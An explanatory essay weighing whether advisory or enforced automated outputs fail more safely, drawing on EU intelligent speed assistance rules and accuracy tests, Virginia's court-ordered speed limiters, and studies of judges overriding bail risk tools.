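# Do advisory AI outputs fail more safely than mandatory ones?

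## What it means for an AI output to be advisory or mandatory

An advisory output is a recommendation or warning that has no effect unless a person acts on it. A mandatory output takes effect by itself, and the person affected cannot refuse it at the time; this is also called enforcement. Car makers, aircraft designers, hospitals, social media companies and the developers of coding agents (AI programs that write and run software) all have to choose one or something in between. A common view is that advice fails safely, meaning that it causes little or no harm when it is wrong, and that enforcement does not, because people can ignore a bad recommendation but not a bad command.

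Some of the best-documented systems are simple rules or sensors without machine learning. They are still relevant, because a wrong number that controls a machine does the same damage whether it comes from a neural network or a faulty sensor.

### One wrong speed limit

Suppose a car is travelling at 65 mph, the speed limit, but its intelligent speed assistance (ISA) software registers the limit as 35. ISA detects the speed limit and either warns the driver or limits the car's speed. Some versions read road signs using a camera and image-recognition software, while others look up the car's GPS position on a map of speed limits.

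*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) sets the technical rules for ISA in new cars in the EU and lets manufacturers choose between a warning and a limiter. If the car warns with a light and a sound, the light flashes first, and the sound starts a few seconds later and stops within five seconds. The driver can see that this is a fast road and carries on. The mistake annoys the driver a little and may make them trust the next warning less.

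If the same car has a European-style limiter, the software cuts engine power and the car starts to slow. The driver can suspend the limiter by pressing the accelerator harder, and the car then picks up speed again. This is overridable enforcement, which means that the output takes effect by default but a person can cancel it by a deliberate act. An override is a person's decision to reject or cancel what the system recommends or does. In this case, the driver overrides the limiter after the car has unexpectedly slowed for a moment, which is a small but real hazard if a lorry is close behind.

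In Virginia the driver may have no such option. *Virginia enacts first-of-its-kind speed limiter program for reckless drivers* (Boleman, 2026) describes a law, in force since July 1, 2026, that lets judges order convicted speeders to install a limiter. WTOP's *New Virginia law lets judges put the brakes on extreme speeders* describes a demonstration in which the driver pushed the accelerator to the floor, an alarm sounded, and the car stayed at 25 mph. Tampering with the device is a crime. According to the Royal Examiner, the device limits engine power without braking abruptly and allows about 10 mph over the limit. So the car in the example would slow to between 35 and 45 mph in traffic doing 65, and the driver could do little except get off the road.

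That sequence is a good argument against enforcement, but it covers only the case where the output is wrong. Suppose the limit really is 35 mph, or 25, and the driver is speeding. Reagan (2024), in *With the right mindset, speed-limiting technology can be liberating*, puts the average chance of severe injury to a pedestrian at 25% when the car hits them at 25 mph and at 50% when it hits them at 33 mph. A driver who ignores a correct warning can do a great deal of harm, and a limiter that nobody can override prevents it.

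### The scale between advice and enforcement

Engineers have long treated authority as a matter of degree. The standard reference, *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000), adapts a ten-level scale from Sheridan and Verplank (1978). The right-hand column below matches each level to the terms above, which do not appear in the paper.

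| Level | What the computer does | Kind of authority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the person decides and acts | None |
| 2 | Lists all the options | Advisory |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Advisory |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Advisory |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Advisory |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | Overridable enforcement |
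| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Mandatory |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | Mandatory |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its own program so determines | Mandatory |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person | Mandatory |

Levels 7 to 10 differ only in what the person finds out. This doesn't affect whether they can refuse a decision, but people can't complain afterwards about a decision they never heard of. Real products fit the levels only loosely. A European speed limiter is close to level 6, except that the driver cancels it while it is acting, not before. Hospital prescribing software uses its own terms for the same range. A soft stop is an alert the user can dismiss, and a hard stop blocks the action unless a third party allows it.

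Parasuraman and colleagues also separated four functions that a designer can automate to different degrees: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying out the action. The cars in the example all acquire and analyse information in the same way, and the error arises there. They differ only in how they handle the decision and the action. Taking authority away from a system therefore does not make its readings more accurate, and even a very accurate system need not have any authority.

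The scale does not distinguish outputs that start an action, as when an aircraft's flight computer pushes the nose down, from outputs that block one, as when software refuses a prescription or holds a car at 35 mph. This distinction matters for safety. A false block, which stops an action that ought to go ahead, is harmless only if stopping is safe, so blocking is not always the milder of the two. If a coding agent is wrongly stopped from deleting a file, someone can delete it tomorrow, but a patient who does not get an urgent drug gets sicker. With a speed limiter, the harm depends on the road. Being held at 35 mph on an empty suburban road delays the driver by a few seconds, while a driver joining a motorway from a slip road needs to accelerate to stay safe. The Code of Virginia's *Establishment of Intelligent Speed Assistance Program; penalty* requires that the devices not impede safe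 operation of the vehicle, but it does not specify when holding the speed down would do so.

### What advice needs in order to work

The argument for advice is that a person can catch an error before it causes harm. If a system is wrong 5% of the time and people catch 60% of its errors, only 2% of its outputs cause harm. The catch rate, which is the share of wrong outputs that people reject, will be high only if people and the system tend to make different mistakes. A driver who knows the road can tell that a limit of 35 is absurd. But the driver's judgement is at best partly independent of the system's. The European Commission lists vandalised and misplaced signs among the causes of ISA errors, and a misplaced sign can mislead the driver as well as the camera.

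Discretion helps if the person has information that the machine lacks. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of college advisers who work with an algorithm, gives this as the main argument for discretion. It describes advisers and similar officials who override recommendations based on rich, current knowledge of the person in front of them.

A person who is present also needs enough time to form a second opinion, and a warning that sounds one second before a collision leaves none. They also need to understand the case and know where the system tends to go wrong. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) reviews discouraging research on this point, in which people discounted accurate recommendations and relied on inaccurate ones. It adds that automating part of a job can erode the skills a person needs for the rest.

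They also need attention, which can fail in opposite directions. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation without checking it enough, and researchers have produced it in experiments with doctors. Alert fatigue is the loss of attention to warnings or prompts from seeing too many of them, and hospital records contain plenty of evidence of it. The US Federal Aviation Administration's design standard *Automation* (2003) tells designers to give users an active role so that they stay aware of what the system is doing.

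Finally, they need the authority to disagree, in practice as well as under the rules. A clerk who may override the computer but has to justify every override to a manager has less authority in practice than the rules grant.

### The cost comparison

Let *p* be the chance that an output is wrong, *d* the catch rate, and *r* the wrongful rejection rate, which is the share of correct outputs that people reject. Let *W* be the loss from following a wrong output and *R* the loss from rejecting a correct one.

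Advice does harm when people follow a wrong output, which happens with probability *p*(1 − *d*), and when they reject a right one, which happens with probability (1 − *p*)*r*. Enforcement removes the possibility of rejection, so it does harm whenever the output is wrong. The expected costs are:

- Advice: *p*(1 − *d*)*W* + (1 − *p*)*rR*
- Enforcement: *pW*

Enforcement causes less harm when (1 − *p*)*rR* is greater than *pdW*, that is, when the harm from wrongful rejections exceeds the harm people prevent by catching errors.

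Suppose a system is wrong 5% of the time, and people who are free to overrule it catch 60% of its errors but also reject 40% of its correct outputs. Out of 1,000 outputs, 50 are wrong and 950 are right. If the outputs are advisory, people follow 20 of the wrong ones and reject 380 of the right ones. The total harm is 20*W* + 380*R*, where *W* is the harm from following a wrong output and *R* is the harm from rejecting a right one. Making the outputs mandatory changes the total to 50*W*, because people follow 30 more wrong outputs but no longer reject the 380 right ones. Mandatory outputs therefore do less harm as long as *W* is less than about 12.7 times *R* (380 divided by 30).

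That result arises because correct outputs are much more common than errors, so rejecting even a moderate share of them loses more than these people save by catching over half of the errors. If they rejected only 10% of correct outputs, with everything else the same, advisory outputs would do better once *W* exceeded about 3.2 times *R*.

The break-even point is very sensitive to *p*, and *p* depends on what one counts. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, found one car's ISA 98.39% accurate by distance driven but only 90.3% by event, Autonomous Vehicle International reported. With the catch and rejection rates from the worked example, the distance figure would favour enforcement until *W* was about 41 times *R*. The event figure, which is closer to what the formula needs, lowers that multiple to about 6. The European Commission's road test requires the correct limit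 on only 90% of the distance, which is tolerable if drivers can override the device but worrying if they cannot.

Overridable enforcement fits the same formula with different values of *d* and *r*. Making people take a deliberate step to cancel will usually lower both rates. This helps if the extra effort deters careless rejections more than justified ones. Suppose it cut wrongful rejections from 40% to 10% and catches only from 60% to 50%. Overridable enforcement would then beat the mandatory kind once *W* was more than 3.8 times *R*, compared with 12.7 times for plain advice. These numbers are invented, but they show why so many designers choose something between advisory and mandatory.

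The formula leaves out the effort of catching errors and the time people spend checking outputs that turn out to be fine. It also treats a wrong output as equally harmful whether a person follows it or a machine imposes it. This favors enforcement, because someone who follows bad advice can often change course halfway.

### When the veto carries no information

When *d* equals *r*, people reject wrong outputs and right ones at the same rate. If 5% of all outputs are wrong, then 5% of the rejected ones are wrong too, so a person's rejection gives no information about whether the output was wrong.

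When *d* = *r*, the veto is uninformative and the expected loss from advice is (1 − *d*) × *pW* + *d* × (1 − *p*)*R*. This is a weighted average of *pW*, the loss from enforcing every output, and (1 − *p*)*R*, the loss from rejecting every output, which is equivalent to switching the system off. Advice therefore can't do better than the better of those two options. A human veto is worth having only when *d* exceeds *r* by enough to make advice better than both.

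*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) is an unusually careful test of whether overrides carry information. It covers 37,855 bail cases heard by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city between 2016 and 2020. For each defendant, the judge saw risk scores and a recommendation to release or detain before trial. The tool was a simple points system based on factors such as age and prior convictions, not machine learning, though its predictions came close to those of a more sophisticated model. Its output was purely advisory, and judges overrode 18% of its recommendations, including 12% of those to release and 54% of those to detain.

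Judging those overrides is hard because a defendant in jail cannot skip court or commit a new offence outside, so nobody observes what they would have done if released. To address this, Angelova and colleagues used the near-random assignment of cases to judges. Some judges release almost everyone, and the behaviour of their defendants indicates how the people whom stricter judges detain would have behaved. From this the researchers estimated how much misconduct there would have been if the algorithm had picked whom to release, while releasing the same share of defendants as each judge did. Because the share is the same, a judge does not score badly merely for being stricter or more lenient than the tool.

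By this measure, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, their discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. An estimated 69% did worse than choosing at random whom to release, although that estimate is imprecise (a standard error of 14 points). Even releasing everybody would have produced a lower misconduct rate, an estimated 14.7%, than the 15.9% among the people the judges chose to release.

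Judges who do worse than chance also do worse than if they had overridden the tool at random. Random overrides, at the rates seen in this court, would still have led to the release of a slightly safer group than average, because the remaining decisions would follow the algorithm's ranking. The conditions for good advice were poor. Hearings generally lasted less than five minutes, and judges usually made up their minds beforehand, from the same report that contained the scores. Angelova and colleagues found that the weaker judges gave too much weight to facts such as an out-of-state address. They also became harsher towards low-risk defendants after another defendant on release was arrested for a serious violent crime.

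The remaining 10% of judges beat the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues did, but they seem to have made better use of information outside the scores. In a survey, they put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources. Performance in the first half of a judge's cases predicted performance in the second half, which suggests skill rather than luck. Most estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to identify the good ones reliably, so it would be hard to let only them override.

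The study shows that the typical override in this court made predictions worse. This is strong evidence against assuming that a human veto must help, but it comes from one city and one kind of decision. The study does not measure *d* and *r* directly. It also does not show what would happen if the city enforced the tool's own recommendations, which imply a different release rate from that of many judges.

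The veto has worked elsewhere. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examined staff who use a risk score to screen calls to a child maltreatment hotline. The staff were less likely to follow the tool when the displayed score was an incorrect estimate of the risk, even when an override needed a supervisor's approval. In the terms used here, *d* was higher than *r*. One has to find out for each setting whether people's objections are informative.

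### What the formula leaves out

The calculation averages over outputs, which hides how errors cluster. A 5% error rate could mean that every driver gets an occasional wrong limit, or that the map is wrong on a few roads and every car with that map slows down on them every day. For someone who lives on one of those roads, *p* is close to 1. Human mistakes tend to be more scattered. When Reagan, a safety researcher, tried a GPS-based limiter, it was mostly accurate on his route, but a colleague kept getting wrong limits near home and had to use a temporary override button.

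The single number *W* represents irreversible harm poorly. An average can include both a lost half-hour and a death, but later savings can make up only for the half-hour. When the worst outcome is rare and very bad, the whole comparison depends on a guess about its size and frequency, which may be based on little data.

The formula also counts each wrong output once, although an error keeps doing damage until somebody fixes it. The European Commission requires manufacturers to offer map updates at least once a year, so a wrong entry could remain for many months in a car that relies on its map. Overrides can speed up the repair because they show where people think the system is wrong. The maker of the limiter that Reagan tested corrected its maps after hearing about the errors. Enforcement allows no overrides, so the operator needs another way to learn of mistakes, such as an appeals process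 or regular audits.

Last, *d* and *r* can change, because people adjust to the system and to what happens to them when they disagree with it. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, compared bail cases in which judges did and did not receive a recommendation. In marginal cases, a recommendation of leniency raised the number of lenient decisions by 30 to 40%. The recommendation was new, but the risk predictions had not changed, as McKay explains in *Who decides?* (2025). Albright's interpretation is that judges would suffer less personally for a mistake if they had followed the recommendation.

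Pressure can also make people more likely to follow advisory outputs. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that just before a re-election vote, judges became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain. Their decisions returned to normal shortly after the election, and misconduct rates had hardly changed.

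## Speed warnings and overridable limiters in new cars

Intelligent speed assistance (ISA) is a good case for comparing levels of authority, because researchers have estimated how many crashes its advisory, overridable and mandatory versions would each prevent. Since July 2024, the EU has required new cars to have a warning or an overridable limiter. It does not require the mandatory version, which Virginia's courts can impose.

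### How a car works out the limit

A well-equipped car combines a camera, a digital map and satellite positioning to determine the speed limit. The camera can pick up temporary signs at roadworks that the map does not contain. Software then produces a single number, which EU law calls the perceived speed limit. The European Commission regards this combination as the state of the art but does not require it. The Commission says that where a sign shows a number, the sign should take precedence over anything stored in the car.

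Signs with numbers are the easiest for the software to interpret. A sign that marks the edge of a town or the end of a restriction changes the limit without stating it, so the software also needs the national rules. The regulation therefore includes a catalogue of each country's signs. Other limits depend on the weather, the time of day or whether the car is towing a trailer, but the software may ignore these conditions and assume the most common case. When it cannot determine a limit, it may show a guess with a question mark beside it, one of the few indications of uncertainty that a driver gets.

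The approval test is a drive of about 400 km that must include towns, country roads and motorways. The car must get the speed limit right for 90% of the total distance and 80% of the distance on each type of road. These requirements apply only where the signs are undamaged, uncovered and correctly placed and the weather is clear. A car can therefore pass and still perform badly in rain or where a hedge covers the sign.

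### Four kinds of feedback

Manufacturers can choose among four ways of telling the driver about the limit or holding the car to it:

- a flashing light, followed by a sound
- a flashing light, followed by vibration or extra resistance in the accelerator pedal
- extra resistance in the pedal, with no light
- a speed control function, which reduces engine power to bring the car down to the limit

The warnings are short. The five-second sound starts after six seconds for a driver just over the limit, and after three for one who is 30% over. Pedal feedback that follows a light lasts at most 12 seconds, and pedal resistance alone lasts at most 20. After that, a driver who holds a steady speed above the limit gets no further warning until the limit drops. The Commission set these maximums to reduce annoyance, but they also make the warnings weakest for drivers who have decided to speed.

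A stiffer accelerator pedal falls between advice and overridable enforcement. The regulation classes it as a warning, but the car slows down if the driver keeps the same pressure on the pedal. The distinction is even less clear under cruise control. The driver's foot is off the pedal and can't feel the feedback, so a car that normally gives it must either sound a warning or slow down by itself.

### Compulsory to fit, optional to obey

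ISA, which news reports often call mandatory, is mandatory only for the manufacturer. The driver can override the limiter, and the regulation forbids designs that require pushing the accelerator all the way to the floor to do so. The driver can also switch off the feedback or the entire system. The system comes back on each time the car starts.

The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) wanted switching the system off to require a sequence of actions, so that drivers would see the difference between cancelling one intervention and disabling the whole system. The final text sets no minimum number of steps and requires only that switching the system back on takes no more steps than switching it off.

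Sources also conflict on where the rule applies. Autocar's *Call for action as speed limit assist tech fails real-world tests* describes ISA as compulsory in new cars in both the EU and the UK. *Intelligent Speed Assistance mandatory on all new cars from Sunday 7 July*, a July 2024 comment from the British motoring organisation RAC, explains that the UK had no such requirement at the time, although manufacturers were unlikely to remove the feature from British cars.

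The Commission left the driver in charge because the speed limit is often ambiguous. Signs go missing, bad weather hides them, and some restrictions are complicated or only implied. The driver therefore always remains responsible for obeying the law, and ISA is a "best-effort" aid. The Commission also did not want to require the software to interpret signs better than an average driver can.

This is a sound argument for an override but a weaker one for an off switch, because a driver who can cancel a wrong limit does not need to disable the system to stay safe. The case for an off switch has more to do with whether drivers will accept the system, since a driver whose car beeps wrongly on every trip will want a way to stop the beeping.

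### What drivers did with an overridable limiter

The best evidence on behaviour comes from trials that University of Leeds researchers ran for the UK Department for Transport between 2004 and 2006. Seventy-nine drivers used cars with a speed limiter they could override. They included men and women of different ages, private and company drivers, and people who did and did not intend to speed. The limiter was off for the first month while the researchers recorded normal driving. It came on by default for the next four months and was off again for the last month.

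Carsten, one of the researchers, reports that the limiter cut the share of distance driven above the speed limit from 40% to 35% on 30 mph roads and from 31% to 25% on 70 mph roads, reductions of only about an eighth and a fifth. Part of the remaining speeding was only slightly above the limit, because the device allowed some leeway before it cut in. The fastest driving changed much more. The 85th percentile speed, which drivers stay below 85% of the time, dropped by about 2.5 mph on 30 mph roads and over 4 mph on 70 mph roads, and very high speeds became rare.

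In the trials, limiters hardly changed how people drove below the speed limit. There was therefore no sign of the worry that drivers would stay at the limit and stop adjusting to conditions.

When the limiter was switched off in the final month, the drivers went back to their old speeds. This is good evidence that the limiter had caused the change, because the cars were still recording the same drivers. It also shows that four months of practice did not teach them to drive more slowly. Their stated intention to speed stayed lower than before even though their actual speeds rose, which is a reason to be careful with surveys on this subject.

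Drivers' satisfaction with the limiter was slightly negative at first, then turned positive, and was highest after the limiter was removed. It is therefore not obvious that people would prefer a warning, the milder option, to a limiter.

### Estimates of crashes prevented

The estimates for the three versions convert a change in speed into a change in crashes, using past research on how the two are related. They rely on this method because nobody has fitted the versions to millions of cars and counted the casualties. The results depend heavily on both the speed change and the conversion.

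Carsten and Tate (2005), in *Intelligent speed adaptation*, had little data on how people respond to advice in the long term. From a review of earlier research, they assumed that a warning would close 40% of the gap between the average speed and the limit. If traffic averaged 35 mph on a 30 mph road, the warning would bring it down to 33. They also assumed each reduction of 1 km/h cuts injury crashes by 3%, so a drop of 2 mph, or 3.2 km/h, would prevent about a tenth of them. They assumed the overridable limiter would have half the effect of the mandatory one, because drivers in shorter trials had changed their speed about half as much.

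In *Speed Limit Adherence and its Effect on Road Safety and Climate Change* (2008), Carsten, Lai and colleagues used recorded speeds from the UK trials. They based their figures for the overridable limiter, which they call "voluntary", on the four months of driving with the limiter. For the mandatory limiter, they used only the driving in which nobody had overridden it. They had not tested a warning, so they estimated its effect by scaling down that of the overridable limiter, using the difference between the two in a French project called LAVIA.

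The table gives the estimated reductions if every suitable vehicle had the system. The LAVIA ranges come from a comparison by SWOV, the Dutch institute for road safety research. SWOV labels the middle row of its comparison "warning", but that row's figures for Carsten and Tate's project are for the overridable version.

| Estimate | Type of crash | Advisory | Overridable | Mandatory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
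| Carsten and Tate | Injury | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| Carsten and Tate | Fatal | 18% | 19% | 37% |
| Carsten and colleagues | Injury | 2.7% | 12.0% | 28.9% |
| LAVIA, in SWOV | Serious injury | 0–3% | 1–11% | 0–9% |
| LAVIA, in SWOV | Fatal | 4–7% | 3–17% | 8–16% |

The British estimates disagree most about warnings. Carsten and Tate estimated that warnings would work as well as an overridable limiter, while the later estimate has them working less than a quarter as well. The change comes mostly from replacing an assumption about whether drivers obey warnings with measurements from the French cars. *Quantifying the Foregone Benefits of Intelligent Speed Assist*, an Australian paper, similarly cautions that its own estimates for the advisory version could be far too high, because drivers can ignore a warning.

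The estimate for mandatory limiters rose from 20% to 28.9%. Carsten and Tate mainly used average speeds, corrected for how widely speeds vary. Carsten and colleagues used the full spread of speeds and chose risk curves to suit a device that mainly removes fast driving. Their method probably counts a larger benefit from stopping the fastest drivers.

I would not lean on the exact size of the gap, though.

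The method for estimating the benefit of a mandatory limiter probably overstates it, because it leaves out driving done while the limiter was overridden. For example, if a driver on a 30 mph road covers half the distance at 25 mph in traffic and the other half at 40 mph after overriding the limiter, the method counts only the half at 25 mph. With a real mandatory limiter, the car would travel at 25 mph for half the distance and 30 mph for the rest. The leeway in the trial device biases the estimate in the opposite direction.

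On most urban roads, Carsten and colleagues also used one risk curve for warnings and another for both kinds of limiter, so part of the difference there may come from the choice of curve. On main roads with a 60 mph limit, they used the same curve for all three, and the savings were 11% for advice, 19% for the overridable limiter and 23% for the mandatory one. The order is the same as in the national totals, but the differences are much smaller. On main roads with a 30 mph limit, the overridable limiter saved 10% and the mandatory one 54%. Drivers overrode the limiter most often on urban main roads and motorways, so overriding reduced the savings most on some of the roads where people walk and cycle.

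The LAVIA trial produced a different ranking. French researchers combined the speeds from the trial with the injury risk in frontal and side impacts, and found that the version drivers could select would prevent the most deaths and serious injuries. They estimated that it would reduce injury rates by 6 to 16%, depending on the road and the type of impact. The ranges in the table overlap too much to show whether the selectable or the mandatory version is better, but they suggest that the large advantage of mandatory limiters in the British results may not carry over to other countries. *Cost Benefit Analysis of Intelligent Speed Adaptation* (2010), an Australian analysis, doesn't help answer the question because it applied the speed changes from the UK trials to Australian roads.

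Together, the estimates are good evidence that limiters prevent more crashes than warnings, but weaker evidence that mandatory limiters prevent many more than overridable ones. They also leave out some drawbacks. Carsten and Tate did not count longer journey times, because they considered time saved by speeding an illegal benefit. Neither British estimate includes crashes that might happen if the system had the wrong speed limit. Carsten and Tate expected reliability to approach 100%, having detected no failures in three months of road trials with one test car on prepared routes.

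### How often the limit is wrong

Cars on sale today do not come close to that. In 2026 Thatcham Research drove three models for a little over 4,500 miles on many kinds of road. It scored them by distance, as the EU test does, and also by whether they showed the right limit each time the limit changed. Delays of up to two seconds did not count as errors. Auto Express' *In-car speed limit warning tech fails to read road signs* gives the results:

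| Car | Correct by distance | Correct at changes of limit |
|---|---|---|
| MG ZS | 91.3% | 74.3% |
| Tesla Model Y | Nearly 98% | 82.6% |
| BMW i5 | 98.39% | 90.3% |

Both columns can be true because errors tend to be short. On a 100-mile drive where the limit changes 20 times, a car that gets five of the changes wrong would score 75% by event. If each mistake lasts 1.8 miles, until the next sign corrects it, the car shows the wrong limit for nine miles and scores 91% by distance. A long motorway stretch with one limit adds many correct miles to the distance score but only one event to the event score.

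The event score is more relevant to safety because limits change where the road does, such as at the edge of a village or the start of roadworks, and drivers need the correct limit at that point. Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Vehicle Assistance* (2024), a draft from the body that rates new cars for safety in Europe, awards points for exceeding 80% on each measure. Thatcham's engineer, Yousif Al-Ani, told Auto Express that the minimum should probably be 90% by event, which only the BMW reached.

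Three cars are a small sample. According to Autocar, Thatcham thinks the systems in these cars represent about 10% of those in new cars, so the other 90% could be better or worse.

An error rate also doesn't show how large the errors are. The Tesla's errors were usually 10 mph, while the BMW made fewer but larger ones. All three cars sometimes displayed limits that do not exist on British roads, including 5 and 100 mph. In *Real-world testing reveals weaknesses in intelligent speed assist approval framework* (Awan, 2026), Al-Ani proposes filtering out any reading that is not a legal limit in the country. This is easy to do and would catch the most absurd errors before they reach the driver or the engine, but it would miss plausible errors, such as a reading of 30 on a 40 mph road.

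### What a wrong limit costs

The harm depends on whether the system reads the speed limit as too high or too low. If it reads the limit as too high, a speeding driver gets no warning and the limiter does not hold the car back, so warnings and limiters fail in much the same way. The driver loses the benefit of intelligent speed assistance but is no worse off than in a car without it, unless they trust the display over the signs.

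If the system's speed limit is too low, as with the false 35 on a 65 mph road, a limiter does more harm than a warning. The regulation allows limiters in cars and light vans to brake as well as reduce engine power, slowing the vehicle by up to 3 metres per second squared. At that rate, the car loses about 13 mph if the driver takes two seconds to press the pedal harder. Many limiters will slow the car more gently.

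After an override, the limiter stays suspended until the car is back at or below the perceived limit, the limit drops, or the driver takes their foot off the accelerator for more than six seconds. A single push is therefore usually enough to override a wrong limit, but it also lets a driver who rejects a correct limit keep speeding.

Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set speed and a distance from the car ahead, can make ISA errors more serious if it follows the ISA reading. Thatcham warns that an implausible limit can then cause harsh braking or acceleration. A reading that is too high becomes dangerous in itself, because the car may speed up. A manufacturer can turn an advisory output into an enforced one by connecting it to another system.

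None of these trials or tests measured how often drivers notice a wrong limit. Drivers probably usually notice when the limit is absurdly low, because they feel the car slow or hear the alarm and can see that the limit doesn't suit the road. They probably notice much less often when the limit is too high, because nothing draws their attention to it.

### Switching off, and what the EU knows

A driver who switches ISA off rejects all of its outputs in advance, including the correct ones, so ISA provides no safety benefit on that trip.

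There are good reasons to expect drivers to switch the system off commonly. The Forum of European Road Safety Research Institutes (FERSI, 2022) relayed a warning that drivers in tests for ETSC found the audible version irritating and would probably switch it off. The European Commission recorded the same concern during its consultation but still allowed the sound. Al-Ani says people now turn the system off because its readings are inaccurate. But he gives no figure, and irritation in a test doesn't show how many drivers actually switch the system off.

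Acceptance of limiters is uncertain too. IIHS's *Intelligent Speed Assistance Test and Rating Protocol* (2026), a draft from a US research body funded by insurers, cites a survey in which about half of drivers said they would accept a system that slowed the car. The UK drivers' growing satisfaction suggests that some of the others might change their minds after using one, if it usually identified the speed limit correctly.

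The EU should be able to replace some of this guesswork with data. Manufacturers must report how much driving is done with ISA on and off, broken down by the four kinds of feedback. They must also report how much is done with drivers observing or overriding the limit the system detects, and how long the system stays on before drivers switch it off. From July 2024, national approval authorities had to pass on combined figures at least every six months for two years, but no results appear to be public.

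Even if the Commission published these figures, they would not show whether the overrides were justified. The figures are based on the limit the car perceives, so a driver who overrides a misread 35 limit on a fast road counts the same as one who ignores a real 35 limit outside a school. To tell these cases apart, manufacturers would have to check a sample of overrides against the actual limits on those roads.

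There also seems to be no real-world measurement yet of ISA's effect on casualties. EU road deaths fell 2% in 2024, to 19,900 (ETSC, 2026), but ISA became compulsory in all new cars only halfway through that year, and most cars on the road were older. The Commission plans to evaluate the wider package of vehicle safety rules in 2027.

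## Court-ordered speed limiters that drivers cannot switch off

Virginia requires speed limiters for drivers who have a conviction or have accumulated demerit points, usually for speeding. The devices find the speed limit from GPS and a map, without machine learning, and stop the car from accelerating past it.

### Who gets a limiter

In Virginia, driving 20 mph over the limit, or over 85 mph on any road, counts as reckless driving. Judges may order a speed limiter for anyone convicted of it. Boleman reports that they must order one for 60 days to six months if the driver was going faster than 100 mph. The period for street racing is six months to two years.

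Drivers can also get a limiter without a court order. When a driver collects too many demerit points, the Virginia DMV, which issues licences, imposes a 90-day suspension and gives the driver 30 days to choose nine months with a limiter instead.

Participants get a restricted licence. They must fit a device to every vehicle they own and may not drive any vehicle without one, including a hire car or work van. Under the Code of Virginia, tampering with the device or trying to bypass it is a Class 1 misdemeanour, punishable by a fine, jail or both.

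### What the device controls

The limiter works through the car's onboard computer. Hurd (2026), in *States Are Forcing Speed-Limiter Devices on 'Super Speeders'*, reports that the device cannot apply the brakes or shut off the engine. The *Model Intelligent Speed Assistance Act* (2026), a template for state laws from the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators, defines these devices as not interacting with the brakes. If the limit is set too low by mistake, the car therefore coasts down, which gives the driver behind more time to react than hard braking would. But the device also cannot enforce a lower limit immediately, so the driver has to brake on entering a slower zone, and the car can exceed the limit on a long downhill.

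The limiter also does not apply changing limits at schools and roadworks, according to VASAP's *Intelligent Speed Assistance Program (ISAP) Client Portal*, the website of the state agency that runs the programme. If a school's limit drops from 35 to 25 mph in the morning, the device would still allow 35. This gap is serious because a few mph greatly affect the risk to a child crossing the road.

### A short override and a lasting error

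The driver gets two overrides per drive, which VASAP measures from when the engine starts to when it is turned off. Each override raises the maximum speed by 5 mph for 30 seconds, according to Hurd, citing the Wall Street Journal. This is hard to reconcile with the Royal Examiner's figure of about 10 mph over the limit. The limiter's output is therefore mandatory except during these small, brief overrides.

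The override works well enough for a brief manoeuvre when the device has the right speed limit. On a 65 mph highway, half a minute at 70 helps a driver pass a lorry or move into a gap.

The override button is nearly useless when the device has the wrong road. Hurd describes complaints of GPS drift, in which the device places the car on a road it isn't on. A car on a 65 mph highway could then get the 35 mph limit of a parallel road. If the driver presses the button as the car starts to coast, the ceiling rises to 40, so the press has no effect until the car has slowed to 40, which is 25 mph below the highway's limit. Thirty seconds after the press, the ceiling falls back to 35. Using both overrides would put the driver at most 440 feet ahead of a car held at 35 the whole time. To get two more overrides, the driver would have to stop on the shoulder and restart the engine.

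The same error can make the override ineffective during a merge. IIHS's *New report provides road map for fleets to roll out anti-speeding tech* (2026) mentions limiters that used the speed limit of a road beside an interstate entrance ramp. If that limit is 35 mph, the driver has to join 65 mph traffic at 40 mph.

Both caps on the override make sense only if the device is right and the driver needs to go faster just briefly. If the device confuses two parallel roads, the error can last as long as they run side by side, and the enforced limit is off by the full difference between their limits. A better override for this case would let the car reach normal highway speed until the device had found its position again. An offender could abuse that on a road where the limit really is 35 mph, but Fortune reports that the devices alert the authorities at every press of the button, and staff could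 check each location against the map.

Drift could also produce a false record of speeding. VASAP treats exceeding the limit as a violation, and device reports can serve as evidence in court. If a device wrongly applied a 35 mph limit to a car going 65 mph, it could log the car as 30 mph over. VASAP's published answers give no procedure for contesting such a reading.

### The first months

By mid-October 2026, courts and the DMV had made 145 referrals and 90 devices were on the road (Harmon, 2026, *Virginia reckless driving program installs 90 devices in first 3 months*). In November, Hurd put the number of drivers at about 100 and mentioned one who had already got into trouble for tampering. Some of the people referred who had no device may not have had time to enrol, but others may have ignored the order.

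Nobody seems to have counted the drift errors. According to GHSA's *Intelligent Speed Assistance* (2026), a guide for state road safety offices that device makers helped to fund, research has not established how often limiters lose their GPS signal either. The share of outputs that are wrong is therefore unknown, though it is the most important number for judging a mandatory device.

No study of the programme's effect on speeding or crashes appears to exist. It is too early to study crashes, because 90 devices running for three full months would cover only about 22 years of driving. A later study will also have to account for participants who chose the limiter over a suspension, since they may already have meant to slow down.

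### The case for enforcement

These drivers have already disregarded advice in the form of speed limit signs, so their wrongful rejection rate is high. In the extreme case where a driver ignores every warning and the device is wrong 5% of the time, enforcement does less harm than advice as long as enforcing a wrong limit is less than 19 times as harmful as ignoring a right one.

Ignoring a correct warning can also do more harm with these drivers, because they exceed the limit by so much. WTOP reported on Patrick Kepp, a Maryland police lieutenant who lost his legs in 2023 when a driver police already knew hit him at 162 mph.

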